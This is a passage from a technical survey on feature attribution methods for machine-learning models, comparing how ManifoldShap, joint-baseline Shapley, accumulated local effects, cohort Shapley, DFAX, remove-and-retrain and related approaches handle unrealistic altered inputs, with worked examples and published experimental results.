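Each feature can be changed, held fixed or left to follow the graph, so 28 features give $3^{28}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, combinations, which is too many to check one by one. The algorithm instead takes a group of combinations and calculates the lowest and highest risk that any of them could produce. If the whole range is on one side of the threshold, it can settle the whole group at once. Otherwise it picks an undecided feature, splits the group into the cases where that feature is held and where it follows the graph, and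 repeats the calculation for each part. This is much faster than checking each combination but still finds every minimal cause.

On artificial graphs, the new algorithm finished every run with up to 28 features within the 180-second limit. It finished two thirds of the runs with 30 features and none with 34. An exhaustive search finished every run only up to 20 features. At that size, its median run took 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new algorithm. Network size had little effect on the running time. These inputs are small for image or text models, and the method only accepts features with two possible values.

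Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to a network that flags households in the US food-assistance programme for a review of their benefits. They built the causal graph from the programme's regulations. The median household had 23 causes with the graph and 50 without it. According to the graph, 14.9% of the causes found without it were spurious. The method takes the graph as given, so this percentage is only as reliable as the graph. A list of 23 causes is also hard for a caseworker to use.

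Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, earlier turned lists of minimal causes into scores. Their somewhat different definition of a cause doesn't allow other features to be held fixed. One of their measures gives higher scores to features in small causes, another counts how many minimal causes a feature belongs to, and a third combines both. They too assume the analyst knows the graph. When the graph is unknown, they suggest changing the chosen features and leaving the rest alone, which measures only direct effects. They also suggest accepting only altered records reasonably common in the data.

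## Can interventions be confined to the region the data cover?

An analyst can confine interventions to realistic records by excluding the impossible records that the interventional Shapley value normally includes. This helps when features are correlated but still vary separately. When features always move together, the confined intervention gives the same result as conditioning.

### Discarding impossible records

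Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a method of this kind, which they named ManifoldShap. The analyst chooses a permitted region $\mathcal Z$ that contains the record to explain. The value function is then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal Z].$$

If "do" means only overwriting entries in the model's input, this equals

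$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal Z\}\big]}{P\big((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal Z\big)},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for permitted records and 0 for all others. In practice, the analyst keeps drawing replacement values until the combined record is permitted, and averages the model's outputs for the permitted records.

Suppose half the applicants are weak women, a quarter are weak men and a quarter are strong men. There are no strong women, so the permitted region excludes them. The company hires every strong applicant. The table gives the scores for strength and gender, in that order.

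| Applicant | Interventional | ManifoldShap | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong man | (3/4, 0) | (3/4, 0) | (5/8, 1/8) |
| Weak man | (−1/4, 0) | (−1/4, 0) | (−3/8, 1/8) |
| Weak woman | (−1/4, 0) | (−1/8, −1/8) | (−1/8, −1/8) |

For the men, ManifoldShap agrees with the interventional value. Keeping "man" and drawing strength from the pool gives strong men and weak men, who both exist, so the analyst discards nothing. For the woman, a quarter of the draws produce a strong woman, and the analyst discards these because no strong women exist in the data. The remaining draws are all weak women, so the average output falls from 1/4 to 0. Her gender therefore gets a negative score even though the model ignores gender.

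With continuous features the change is gradual. In the earlier model $f = x_1$, evaluated at $(1,1)$, both features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the permitted region is the smallest one that contains 99% of the records. With $x_2 = 1$ fixed, $x_1$ can range from about −0.92 to 2.52, and the permitted draws average 0.30. The unused feature $x_2$ gets half of this, 0.15, compared with an interventional value of 0 and a conditional value of 0.4.

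### Choosing the region

One option is to permit every record whose probability density exceeds a threshold. Because densities differ greatly between datasets, Taufiq and colleagues set the threshold so that the permitted region contains a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9%.

With few features, the analyst can estimate the density by placing a small bump on each record and adding up the bumps, which is called kernel density estimation. The estimate's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ records and $d$ features. Halving the error takes four times as many records with 4 features, but about a thousand times as many with 36. Suggested alternatives for data with many features are a variational autoencoder, or a classifier trained to distinguish real records from altered ones.

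ManifoldShap approaches the interventional value as the region grows to include everything. A smaller region protects against strange model behaviour away from the data, but it also makes the features more dependent on each other. In one experiment, $x_2$ was close to the sine of $x_1$, and the model used only $x_1$. When the region contained 80% of the data, the scores of $x_2$ were no longer centred on zero.

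### Which Shapley properties survive

ManifoldShap keeps linearity and completeness, but the scores add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X \in \mathcal Z]$, the model's output at $x$ minus its average output inside the region. Symmetry holds if swapping the two features leaves the model, the density and the region unchanged.

The main loss is the dummy property, that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero influence. Taufiq and colleagues proved that the property holds if the region is a box, meaning that each feature has a permitted range that doesn't depend on the other features. But a box that contains strong men and weak women must also contain strong women. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover regions that exclude impossible combinations.

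They defended this loss by comparing $f$ with a second model that gives the same outputs inside the region and zero outside it. To determine whether a record is in the region, the second model may need a feature that $f$ ignores. They argued that a score of zero for that feature would be misleading, because the two models are indistinguishable inside the region. This is a reasonable position for someone who cares only about behaviour on the data, but it gives up the causality requirement, even though an auditor with access to $f$ can see that it ignores the feature.

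In return, the scores don't change if someone alters the model outside the region. No other method of drawing replacement records with this guarantee is closer to the interventional distribution in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event).

### Discounting instead of discarding

A year earlier, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, had proposed weighting each output by the density $p$ of the record that produced it. Their joint-baseline Shapley value takes absent features from a baseline $x'$ and uses

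$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

An impossible record has a density of zero, so it contributes nothing.

They derived this formula from axioms that apply to the model and the data distribution together. For example, their dummy axiom requires a feature to make no difference only if neither the output nor the density depends on it. The most distinctive axiom, robustness, requires that if two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ satisfy $|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \varepsilon$ everywhere, their value functions differ by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. This condition lets the models differ a lot only where data are rare.

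Conditional values violate this axiom because they divide by the density of the present features. Suppose only one applicant in a million lifts 150 kg. Changing the model's score for such people has little effect once scores are weighted by density, but it completely changes the conditional value of "lifts 150 kg".

Yeh and colleagues estimated the density from the output of a classifier trained to distinguish real records from artificial ones. On photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, this took 74 seconds, while training a surrogate model to estimate conditional values took 2,976 seconds.

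The method's weakness is that it explains the product of the model and the density. If a model gives every applicant 1 point, a strong man's strength in the pool above gets a score of −1/4 with a weak woman as the baseline, only because strong men are rarer than weak women. Taufiq and colleagues gave an example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model, so the product depends only on $x_2$, and $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, gets a score of zero for every record.

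The ImageNet results fit this criticism. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 photographs and measured how much remained of the output, and of the product of output and density. Lower values are better. The joint-baseline value did best on the product, with 0.207 against 0.27 for the ordinary Baseline Shapley value, but it did worse on the output alone, with 0.549 against 0.504.

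### Tests on altered models

Both groups tested their methods on models altered outside the region the data cover. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census income data to which they had added a bias by sex. They then trained it further to reverse the effect of sex outside that region, but its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of the test records. The importance of sex fell sharply under interventional values and by more than half under conditional ones, but hardly changed under joint-baseline values.

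The result for conditional values is weaker than it looks in one respect. A surrogate model learns only from the original model's outputs for real records, so altering the original model elsewhere can't affect it. The result came from altering the surrogate itself. This shows that someone can tamper with the explanation tool, which is a different threat from tampering with the model being explained.

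Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs $x_1$. They then added $5x_2$ to the output, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. On 500 records, they counted how often each method ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$. For the original model, interventional values never did so, while ManifoldShap did for 4% of the records, joint-baseline values for about 20% and conditional values for over 30%. For the altered model, the share rose to over 50% for interventional values but only to about 10% for ManifoldShap.

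In theory, ManifoldShap's share should not have risen at all if the model was altered only outside the permitted region. ManifoldShap may have used a slightly different estimate of that region, or the increase may be due to chance.

ManifoldShap's advantage was larger with more features. In tests with 100, 200 and 500 features, every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, and the model used only $x_1$ inside the region. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first for over 80% of the records, while conditional and joint-baseline values did so for fewer than half. Interventional values ranked $x_2$ first for over 90%. The larger advantage makes sense because mixing hundreds of strongly correlated features from two records will nearly always produce a record unlike any real one.

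They also measured errors, scaling the scores so that their absolute values added up to 1. The reference was the original model's interventional value, so interventional values had no error before the model was altered. In a classification test with a correlation of 0.9, ManifoldShap's errors were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2 after the alteration. The interventional values then had the largest errors, while the conditional values were biased both before and after. The comparison shows that ManifoldShap approximates the original interventional value better than the altered model's own interventional value does, though someone who prefers conditional values would reject this reference.

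The paper's most realistic test of ManifoldShap used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The classifier used only race for realistic records, but outside the permitted region it used two made-up columns that mostly copied race. The interventional, conditional and joint-baseline values each ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and gave the made-up columns values of zero. A second test, on crime data for US communities, had the same outcome.

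However, the experiments appear to have used the same estimated region to build the altered classifier and to explain it. If so, ManifoldShap discards exactly the records where the alteration takes effect. A real auditor would have to estimate the region without the attacker's help. Taufiq and colleagues also acknowledged that alterations inside the region can still change the scores a great deal.

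### Moving in small steps

Another way to stay near the data is to intervene only slightly on each real record. Accumulated local effects, which Apley (2016) introduced in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, combine many small interventions into a curve that shows how the output changes with one feature:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about the same number of records in each.
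2. For each record in an interval, set the feature to the interval's lower end and then to its upper end, keep the other features unchanged, and take the difference in output.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, and subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

For a differentiable model, the result is

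$$f_{j,\text{ALE}}(x_j) = \int_{z_0}^{x_j} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\bigg|\, X_j = z\right] dz - \text{constant},$$

where $z_0$ is near the bottom of the feature's range. The expectation is the distributional influence of feature $j$ among the people who have the value $z$, so the method adds up one such influence for each value.

A feature that the model ignores gets a flat curve at zero, however strongly it correlates with other features. Suppose heavier applicants lift more, and the company scores lifting but not body weight. For an applicant who weighs 72 kg, the analyst changes the weight entry to 70 and then to 75, leaving the lifting entry alone. The score is the same both times. This is true for every applicant, so all the differences are zero, and so is their sum. A plot of average scores by body weight would still rise, because heavier applicants lift more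 and so score higher.

Apley tested the method on 200 records in which $x_2$ was nearly equal to $x_1$ and the outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$. He compared it with partial dependence, which sets the feature to a given value in every record and averages the outputs, and so uses many unrealistic records. For a decision tree with 100 leaf nodes, the accumulated effects were close to the true line and parabola, while the partial dependence curves were far off. He also trained neural networks on 50 versions of the data with noise added. The accumulated effects were accurate every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to use. Computing accumulated effects also takes fewer model runs. It takes two per record however many intervals there are, while partial dependence with 50 values takes 50 per record.

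A curve for one feature can hide effects that depend on other features. For $f = x_1x_2$ with independent features that average zero, the curves for both features are flat because positive and negative differences cancel. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) avoids this by adding up the differences along many separate paths instead of averaging them first. It defines a feature's importance as the variance of the resulting collection of curves.

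Zhu and Apley require a measure to avoid extrapolation and to give absent features zero importance. They don't require the scores to add up to the variance of the output. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with a strong negative correlation, the two features nearly cancel and the output hardly varies, so scores that add up to its variance would both be near zero. They consider this misleading, especially if someone could later change one feature without the other.

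Accumulated local effects avoid the impossibility proof in the same way as derivatives, because they depend on how the model responds to small steps away from real records. They also have the same weakness, since the curves for the earlier model $x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2)$ have slopes of $1+k$ and $-k$. But the steps aren't always small. If nobody lifts between 40 and 60 kg, one interval has to span the gap. The method then detects a steep rise in the gap that derivatives at real records miss, but only by giving some applicants a lifting entry about 20 kg away from their own.

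### Using only observed cases

The strictest form of confinement is to invent no records. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) gives examples of what mixing records can produce: a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, a person who graduated before being born, and a house in the middle of a lake. The paper's cohort Shapley value avoids such records by comparing groups of real people.

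For each feature, the analyst decides who counts as similar to the person being explained, for example everyone who lifts within 5 kg of the same weight. The value of a set of features is the average output among people who are similar on all of them. Suppose four applicants have these scores under the company's original model:

| Applicant | Lifts | Education | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to explain | 50 kg | 12 years | 220 |
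| Second | 50 kg | 16 years | 260 |
| Third | 30 kg | 12 years | 180 |
| Fourth | 30 kg | 16 years | 220 |

The average is 220 for everyone, 240 for those with similar lifting, 200 for those with similar education, and 220 for those similar on both, a group that contains only the person being explained. Lifting gets $\tfrac12(240-220) + \tfrac12(220-200) = 20$, and education gets −20.

This is a conditional Shapley value that counts similar people as matches, although the groups of matches can still be small. Like other conditional values, it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model does not use. Mase and colleagues considered this useful for detecting redlining, where an algorithm disadvantages a protected group without using the protected feature. Two identical features get equal scores if the analyst defines similarity the same way for both.

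Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, made the ban on invented records part of the definition of feature attribution. A score is valid, under their definition, only if the data distribution supports it. Their method, DFAX, takes the classifier's predictions for a dataset and compares two groups of records: those with the same predicted class as the record being explained, and all the others. The score of feature $s$ is

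$$I(x, s) = p_s(x_s \mid \text{same class}) - p_s(x_s \mid \text{other classes}),$$

where $p_s$ is the density of that feature alone. DFAX needs no further access to the classifier, so an outsider can use it on a list of past decisions.

For the strong man in the pool without strong women, DFAX can be worked out with shares instead of densities. Everyone hired is strong and nobody rejected is, so strength gets $1 - 0 = 1$. Everyone hired is a man, as are a third of those rejected, so gender gets $1 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, whereas ManifoldShap gave it zero. DFAX can also miss features that matter. In the earlier example of a company that hires people with exactly one of two qualifications, each qualification is equally common among those hired and those rejected, so both get zero.

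These scores, which Li and Ting present as the influence of a feature's value on the classifier, are better read as a description of which values are typical of a predicted class. Li and Ting accept that methods using invented records measure something different, the model's behaviour over all possible inputs, but think this has limited practical use. However, it is important for auditing whether a model uses a protected feature.

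### When two features always agree

In the earlier pool, where all the men and none of the women are strong, model $A$ hires the strong and model $B$ hires the men. The only permitted records are strong men and weak women. To explain a strong man under model $A$ with ManifoldShap, we start from $v(\text{none}) = 1/2$. If we keep "strong", the only permitted gender is "man", so $v(\text{strength}) = 1$. If we keep "man", the only permitted strength is "strong", so $v(\text{gender}) = 1$ as well. Since $v(\text{both}) = 1$, each feature gets 1/4, which is the conditional answer.

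The table gives the scores of strength and gender for this man under both models. The joint-baseline value uses a weak woman as the baseline.

| Method | Model $A$ | Model $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| Accumulated local effects | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| ManifoldShap | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Joint-baseline Shapley | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Cohort Shapley | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
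| DFAX | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Only the first two methods distinguish the models, and both do so by running them on people who don't exist. A feature with two values can't be changed in small steps, so accumulated local effects have to turn a strong man into a weak man or a strong woman. A better estimate of the permitted region wouldn't help the other methods, because the models give the same outputs on all the real records.

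Strong correlation brings ManifoldShap close to this failure. Taufiq and colleagues found that at a correlation of 0.99 its scores looked much like the conditional ones. In the example with two normal features, at the same correlation, keeping $x_2 = 1$ restricts $x_1$ to between about 0.59 and 1.39. ManifoldShap then gives the unused feature 0.47, close to its conditional value of 0.495.

An analyst can check for this by fixing a feature and seeing how much the others still vary among the permitted draws. If they vary almost as much as in the whole pool, as they do for the men in the pool that includes both weak and strong men, confining the intervention removes the impossible records and leaves most of the intervention intact. If the permitted draws are nearly all alike, the analyst can't tell from the score which feature the model uses, and must either run the model on unrealistic records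 or leave that question unanswered.

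## Can the model be trained so that altered inputs are familiar to it?

An analyst who can retrain the model can make altered inputs familiar to it by hiding some features at random during training. The model then learns to make predictions with features missing, so hiding features later no longer takes it outside its training data. Much of the work on this idea began with a problem in testing explanations.

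### Deletion tests

Researchers often check influence scores by deleting the highest-ranked features and measuring how far the output falls, as Leino's group did with VGG16. Two versions are common for text. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the class the model predicted, and let $R$ be the set of words that the explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when we delete $R$, and sufficiency is the fall when we keep only $R$:

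$$\text{comp} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{suff} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone}).$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives "a great film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "a film" 0.55 and "great" 0.90. An explanation that picks out "great" has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.05.

Texts with missing words are unfamiliar to the model, though, so the probability may fall because the words mattered or only because the model responds erratically to gaps. A method could then do well on the test by finding the deletions that most disrupt the model's output.

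### Remove and retrain

Sara Hooker (not the Hooker of the permutation experiments) and others proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). For image classifiers it works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, with a constant value.
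3. Train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.
4. Repeat this with larger shares of pixels and with other attribution methods.

The further accuracy falls, the better the method was at finding informative pixels. The new model has been trained on images with gaps, so the gaps alone shouldn't cause errors. Sara Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and share of pixels deleted. They also checked the procedure on artificial data, where accuracy did not fall until the deletions reached informative features, at 75% deletion.

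Some well-known methods do badly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran it on CIFAR-10. With the rankings from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Four other methods found pixels whose removal lowered accuracy. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly, even though it satisfies completeness. That experiment required training 120 networks, three for each combination of eight methods and five shares of pixels. Repeating it on ImageNet would have taken too much compute.

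These results don't show that Integrated Gradients misdescribes the original network, because ROAR never tests that network. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

Suppose again that all the men and none of the women who apply to the moving company are strong, and that the company's model selects the strong applicants. A correct explanation ranks strength first. If we delete strength and train a new model on the same decisions, it will use gender instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count the correct explanation as a failure. Sara Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

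Neighbouring pixels are also highly redundant, which gives an advantage to methods that mark whole patches. If a method marks scattered pixels, the retrained network can recover most of the missing information from the pixels next to them, even if the original network relied on exactly the marked ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* provides some evidence for this. One of its methods did slightly worse than the two leaders but caught up when its scores were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Blurring the scores adds no information about the network, so the improvement probably comes from the test.

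### Training on texts with missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disputed the usual argument for retraining. They pointed out that when a particular trained model's output falls after words are removed, there is no doubt that the removal caused the fall. A model that was familiar with the altered text would be a different model.

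Their own objection is that unfamiliar inputs produce explanations people will misunderstand. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on choices such as its random starting values. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a blank symbol. Each score compares the model's output for the word with its output for the blank. The blank never appeared in the training data, so the model did not learn its output for the blank from that data.

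The remedy, called Counterfactual Training, adds a damaged copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Choosing the words at random takes much less computation than computing explanations during training. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six text datasets, but accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from texts given to ordinary models. Using a blank symbol, or stopping the model from attending to the removed words, preserved accuracy best. Filling the gaps with plausible words often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. They treated low accuracy as a sign that the texts were unfamiliar to the model, but this inference seems wrong when the gaps are filled with plausible words. If a language model turns "a great film"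 into "a terrible film", the new text is ordinary, and a good classifier should change its answer.

The training also changed the scores of explanation methods. The table shows sufficiency in percentage points (lower is better) on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the text, and Anchors looks for a few words that nearly always preserve the prediction. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the best, and parallel local search improves several random sets step by step.

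| Explanation method | Ordinary models | Models trained on damaged texts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 |

The negative scores mean that the ordinary models were slightly more confident when given a few selected words than when given the whole text. After the special training, such words were harder to find. Comprehensiveness also got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the score for random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar inputs make these tests easier to pass because they make it easier to find deletions that push the model's confidence to an extreme.

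The ranking of the methods also changed, with Anchors beating LIME on the ordinary models but losing to it on the specially trained ones. The first ranking may still be right, since the two sets of models may suit different methods. A more direct test of the argument would be to check whether the special training makes explanations more similar across models trained from different random starting values. Hase and colleagues said they could not guarantee that the training removes the influence of those values.

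Unlike ROAR, this approach can explain individual predictions of the model in use, but only if that model is the specially trained one. Explaining the specially trained model tells us little about an ordinary model already in service.

### What a model learns from missing entries

Training on gaps also affects the conflict between causality and faithfulness to the data. Suppose the moving company trains a new model on its past decisions and randomly marks entries as "not stated". In the pool of strong men and weak women, the training records teach the model these outputs:

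| Strength | Gender | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Man | 1 |
| Strong | Not stated | 1 |
| Not stated | Man | 1 |
| Not stated | Not stated | 1/2 |

Deleting either entry from a strong man's record leaves the output at 1, and deleting both lowers it to 1/2. The Shapley values for strength and gender are 1/4 each, the same as the conditional values for the old model.

The old model ignored gender, so a score of 1/4 was misleading. The new model uses gender when strength is missing, so the score is correct, and every record needed to compute it is familiar. The two requirements no longer conflict, but only because the company has trained its model to use gender as a substitute for strength, which an auditor may well object to. The training data also included no strong women, so training still doesn't determine how the model treats them.

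When a model is trained on inputs with gaps to predict the correct answer as well as it can, it learns to average over the records that share the visible features. Hiding a feature then has the effect of conditioning on the rest. The surrogate models described earlier work the same way, but a surrogate is separate from the model it explains.

### Language models that have never seen gaps

Most large language models learn to predict the next word from complete text, so a blank in the middle is unfamiliar to them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, left the model unchanged and used a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the text.

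The editor was trained to restore texts with between 5% and 50% of their words hidden, given each text's label. In the test, an attribution method ranks the words by how much they favour the model's answer over the runner-up. The editor receives the text with the top 10% hidden and tries to write replacements that produce the runner-up answer. If the answer doesn't change, the hidden share rises in steps of 10%, up to 50%. The method that needs the smallest share is the most faithful by this test.

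They tested this on Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and counted a rewritten text as unfamiliar if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original texts. The table covers short film reviews and an off-the-shelf version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

| How the important words were replaced | Share of unfamiliar texts |
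|---|---|
| Rewritten by one of two Pythia editors | 1.3–2.6% |
| Rewritten by the larger GPT-J editor | 6.4–10.9% |
| Erased | 19.9–81.4% |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 62.6–80.9% |
| Replaced with a blank symbol | 93.3–98.5% |

Hiding words from the model's attention was one of the two best options for BERT, but it produced mostly unfamiliar texts for Gemma. BERT learned to fill in blanks and Gemma did not, so a way of removing words that suits one model may work badly for another.

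After Gemma was trained further on the reviews, at most 2.3% of the texts from any replacement method were unfamiliar to it. This may only mean that the further training made the model worse at recognising unusual text. But the rankings of the attribution methods were also similar across replacement methods for this version, which suggests the gaps did little harm. For the off-the-shelf version, the three editors produced similar rankings, but these differed from the cruder methods' rankings.

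For the further-trained version on these reviews, ranking words by the size of the derivative required hiding 32% to 36% of them, while Integrated Gradients and a random ranking both required about 44% to 46%. This result is weak evidence against Integrated Gradients, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it with only five steps. For the off-the-shelf version, no attribution method consistently beat a random ranking on news articles.

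Natural text doesn't guarantee a fair test, though. The editor is given the answer it should produce, so if we hide "film" in "a great film", it may fill the gap with "mess". The new word then changes the answer, even if "film" had no influence on the original one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh raised a similar concern, that the editor might have learned shortcuts the model uses and exploit them.

### Making familiarity a condition

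Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put familiarity into their definition of a faithful explanation. Their definition applies to a chosen set of interventions, such as hiding single words, and has two parts:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, within a tolerance $\xi$. If $\Delta$ is the actual change and $\hat\Delta$ the predicted one, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
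- **Validity:** the interventions belong to a family that the model's training covered, either by including the altered inputs or by explicitly regularising the model's behaviour on them.

Suppose an analyst changes a doctor's age to 17 and reports the exact change in the model's output. The report satisfies causality but not faithfulness to the data distribution, because the company never trained its model on teenage doctors. A conditional score for gender can fail causality, since it can credit gender with influence even when editing the gender entry leaves the output unchanged.

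To meet the second condition, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, was trained to restore hidden words. Training hides a random share of the words in each block of text, anywhere from none to all, so the model becomes familiar with blanks as signs of missing words. It learned from 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then from another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

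They also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computation, to see whether the penalty for interpretability grows with scale. Some models predicted the next word and others restored hidden words, each with and without an added layer of named concepts such as "gradient descent". The concept layer carried a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. However, this comparison doesn't measure the penalty for training on text with gaps.

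Madsen and colleagues' method of scoring input words doesn't quite meet their own condition. They define a word's score as the change in output when a blank replaces it, which is a valid intervention for this model. But they compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, along a line from the vector for the blank to the vector for the word. Training included only the two ends of this line, though they describe the points along it as states the model was trained on. Replacing each word with a blank and running the model again would avoid the points in between, but would require one run per word.

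The four interpretability measures assess whether the model detects the concepts, whether the concepts are separate from the rest of its representation, how much of the output passes through them, and whether each concept points to fitting words. All four improved with scale. None checks whether the scores for input words predict the effect of hiding those words, as the agreement condition requires.

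### Tests that disagree

Even if every altered input is familiar, two reasonable tests can prefer different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a test of an explanation $e$ by three choices:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega)].$$

The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each comparison $\omega$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the text without its top-ranked words, and sufficiency uses the text with only those words. ROAR doesn't fit this description because it changes the model.

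They call two tests "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model output, the tests rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, all present, and an output of 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three explanations. Infidelity here is the average squared error in predicting these four drops, and the other two tests use the two highest-scoring features.

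| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on a different test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its pair, features 1 and 2, gives an output of only 1 when kept alone. The second explanation's pair, features 2 and 3, gives 7, the highest of the three. The third wins on comprehensiveness because removing its pair, features 3 and 4, leaves only features 1 and 2 and lowers the output to 1. The tests would still disagree if the model were trained on all 16 combinations of present and absent features.

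Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what people will use the explanation for. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Baseline Shapley value, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries.

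This answer is reasonable if the notice should show how the total divides among the factors. But if the record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the log odds by 4, and the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that record. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it would leave out any two factors that each trigger the same penalty, just as changing one entry at a time missed both strength and the forklift licence.

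## What changes when the features are units inside the model?

Units inside a network raise the same problem as the fields of an application form, because real inputs produce only some patterns of activation. Suppose two units, $a$ and $b$, are both 4 for half of the inputs and both 8 for the other half. Changing only $a$ from 8 to 4 gives the pattern $(4, 8)$, which no input produces, so the later layers were never trained on it. Such patterns are also harder to notice than an impossible application, such as one from a 17-year-old with a doctorate, because people can't tell by looking at several hundred activations whether a real input could produce them.

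Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that copying single activations between inputs can produce activations outside their natural region, for almost every shape that region could have. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1, and that one input gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$. Copying the second unit's activation from the second input into the first gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The only exception is a box, the shape that Taufiq and colleagues' guarantee for unused features also required.

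### Zeroing, averaging and copying

Ablation means replacing a unit's activation and measuring how much the output changes. Suppose the layers after $a$ and $b$ compute

$$g(a, b) = a + 2\max(0,\ b - a - 1).$$

The second term is nonzero only when $b$ exceeds $a$ by more than 1. This happens in neither natural pattern, so the outputs are 4 and 8. Let the influence of $a$ be the average squared change in the output.

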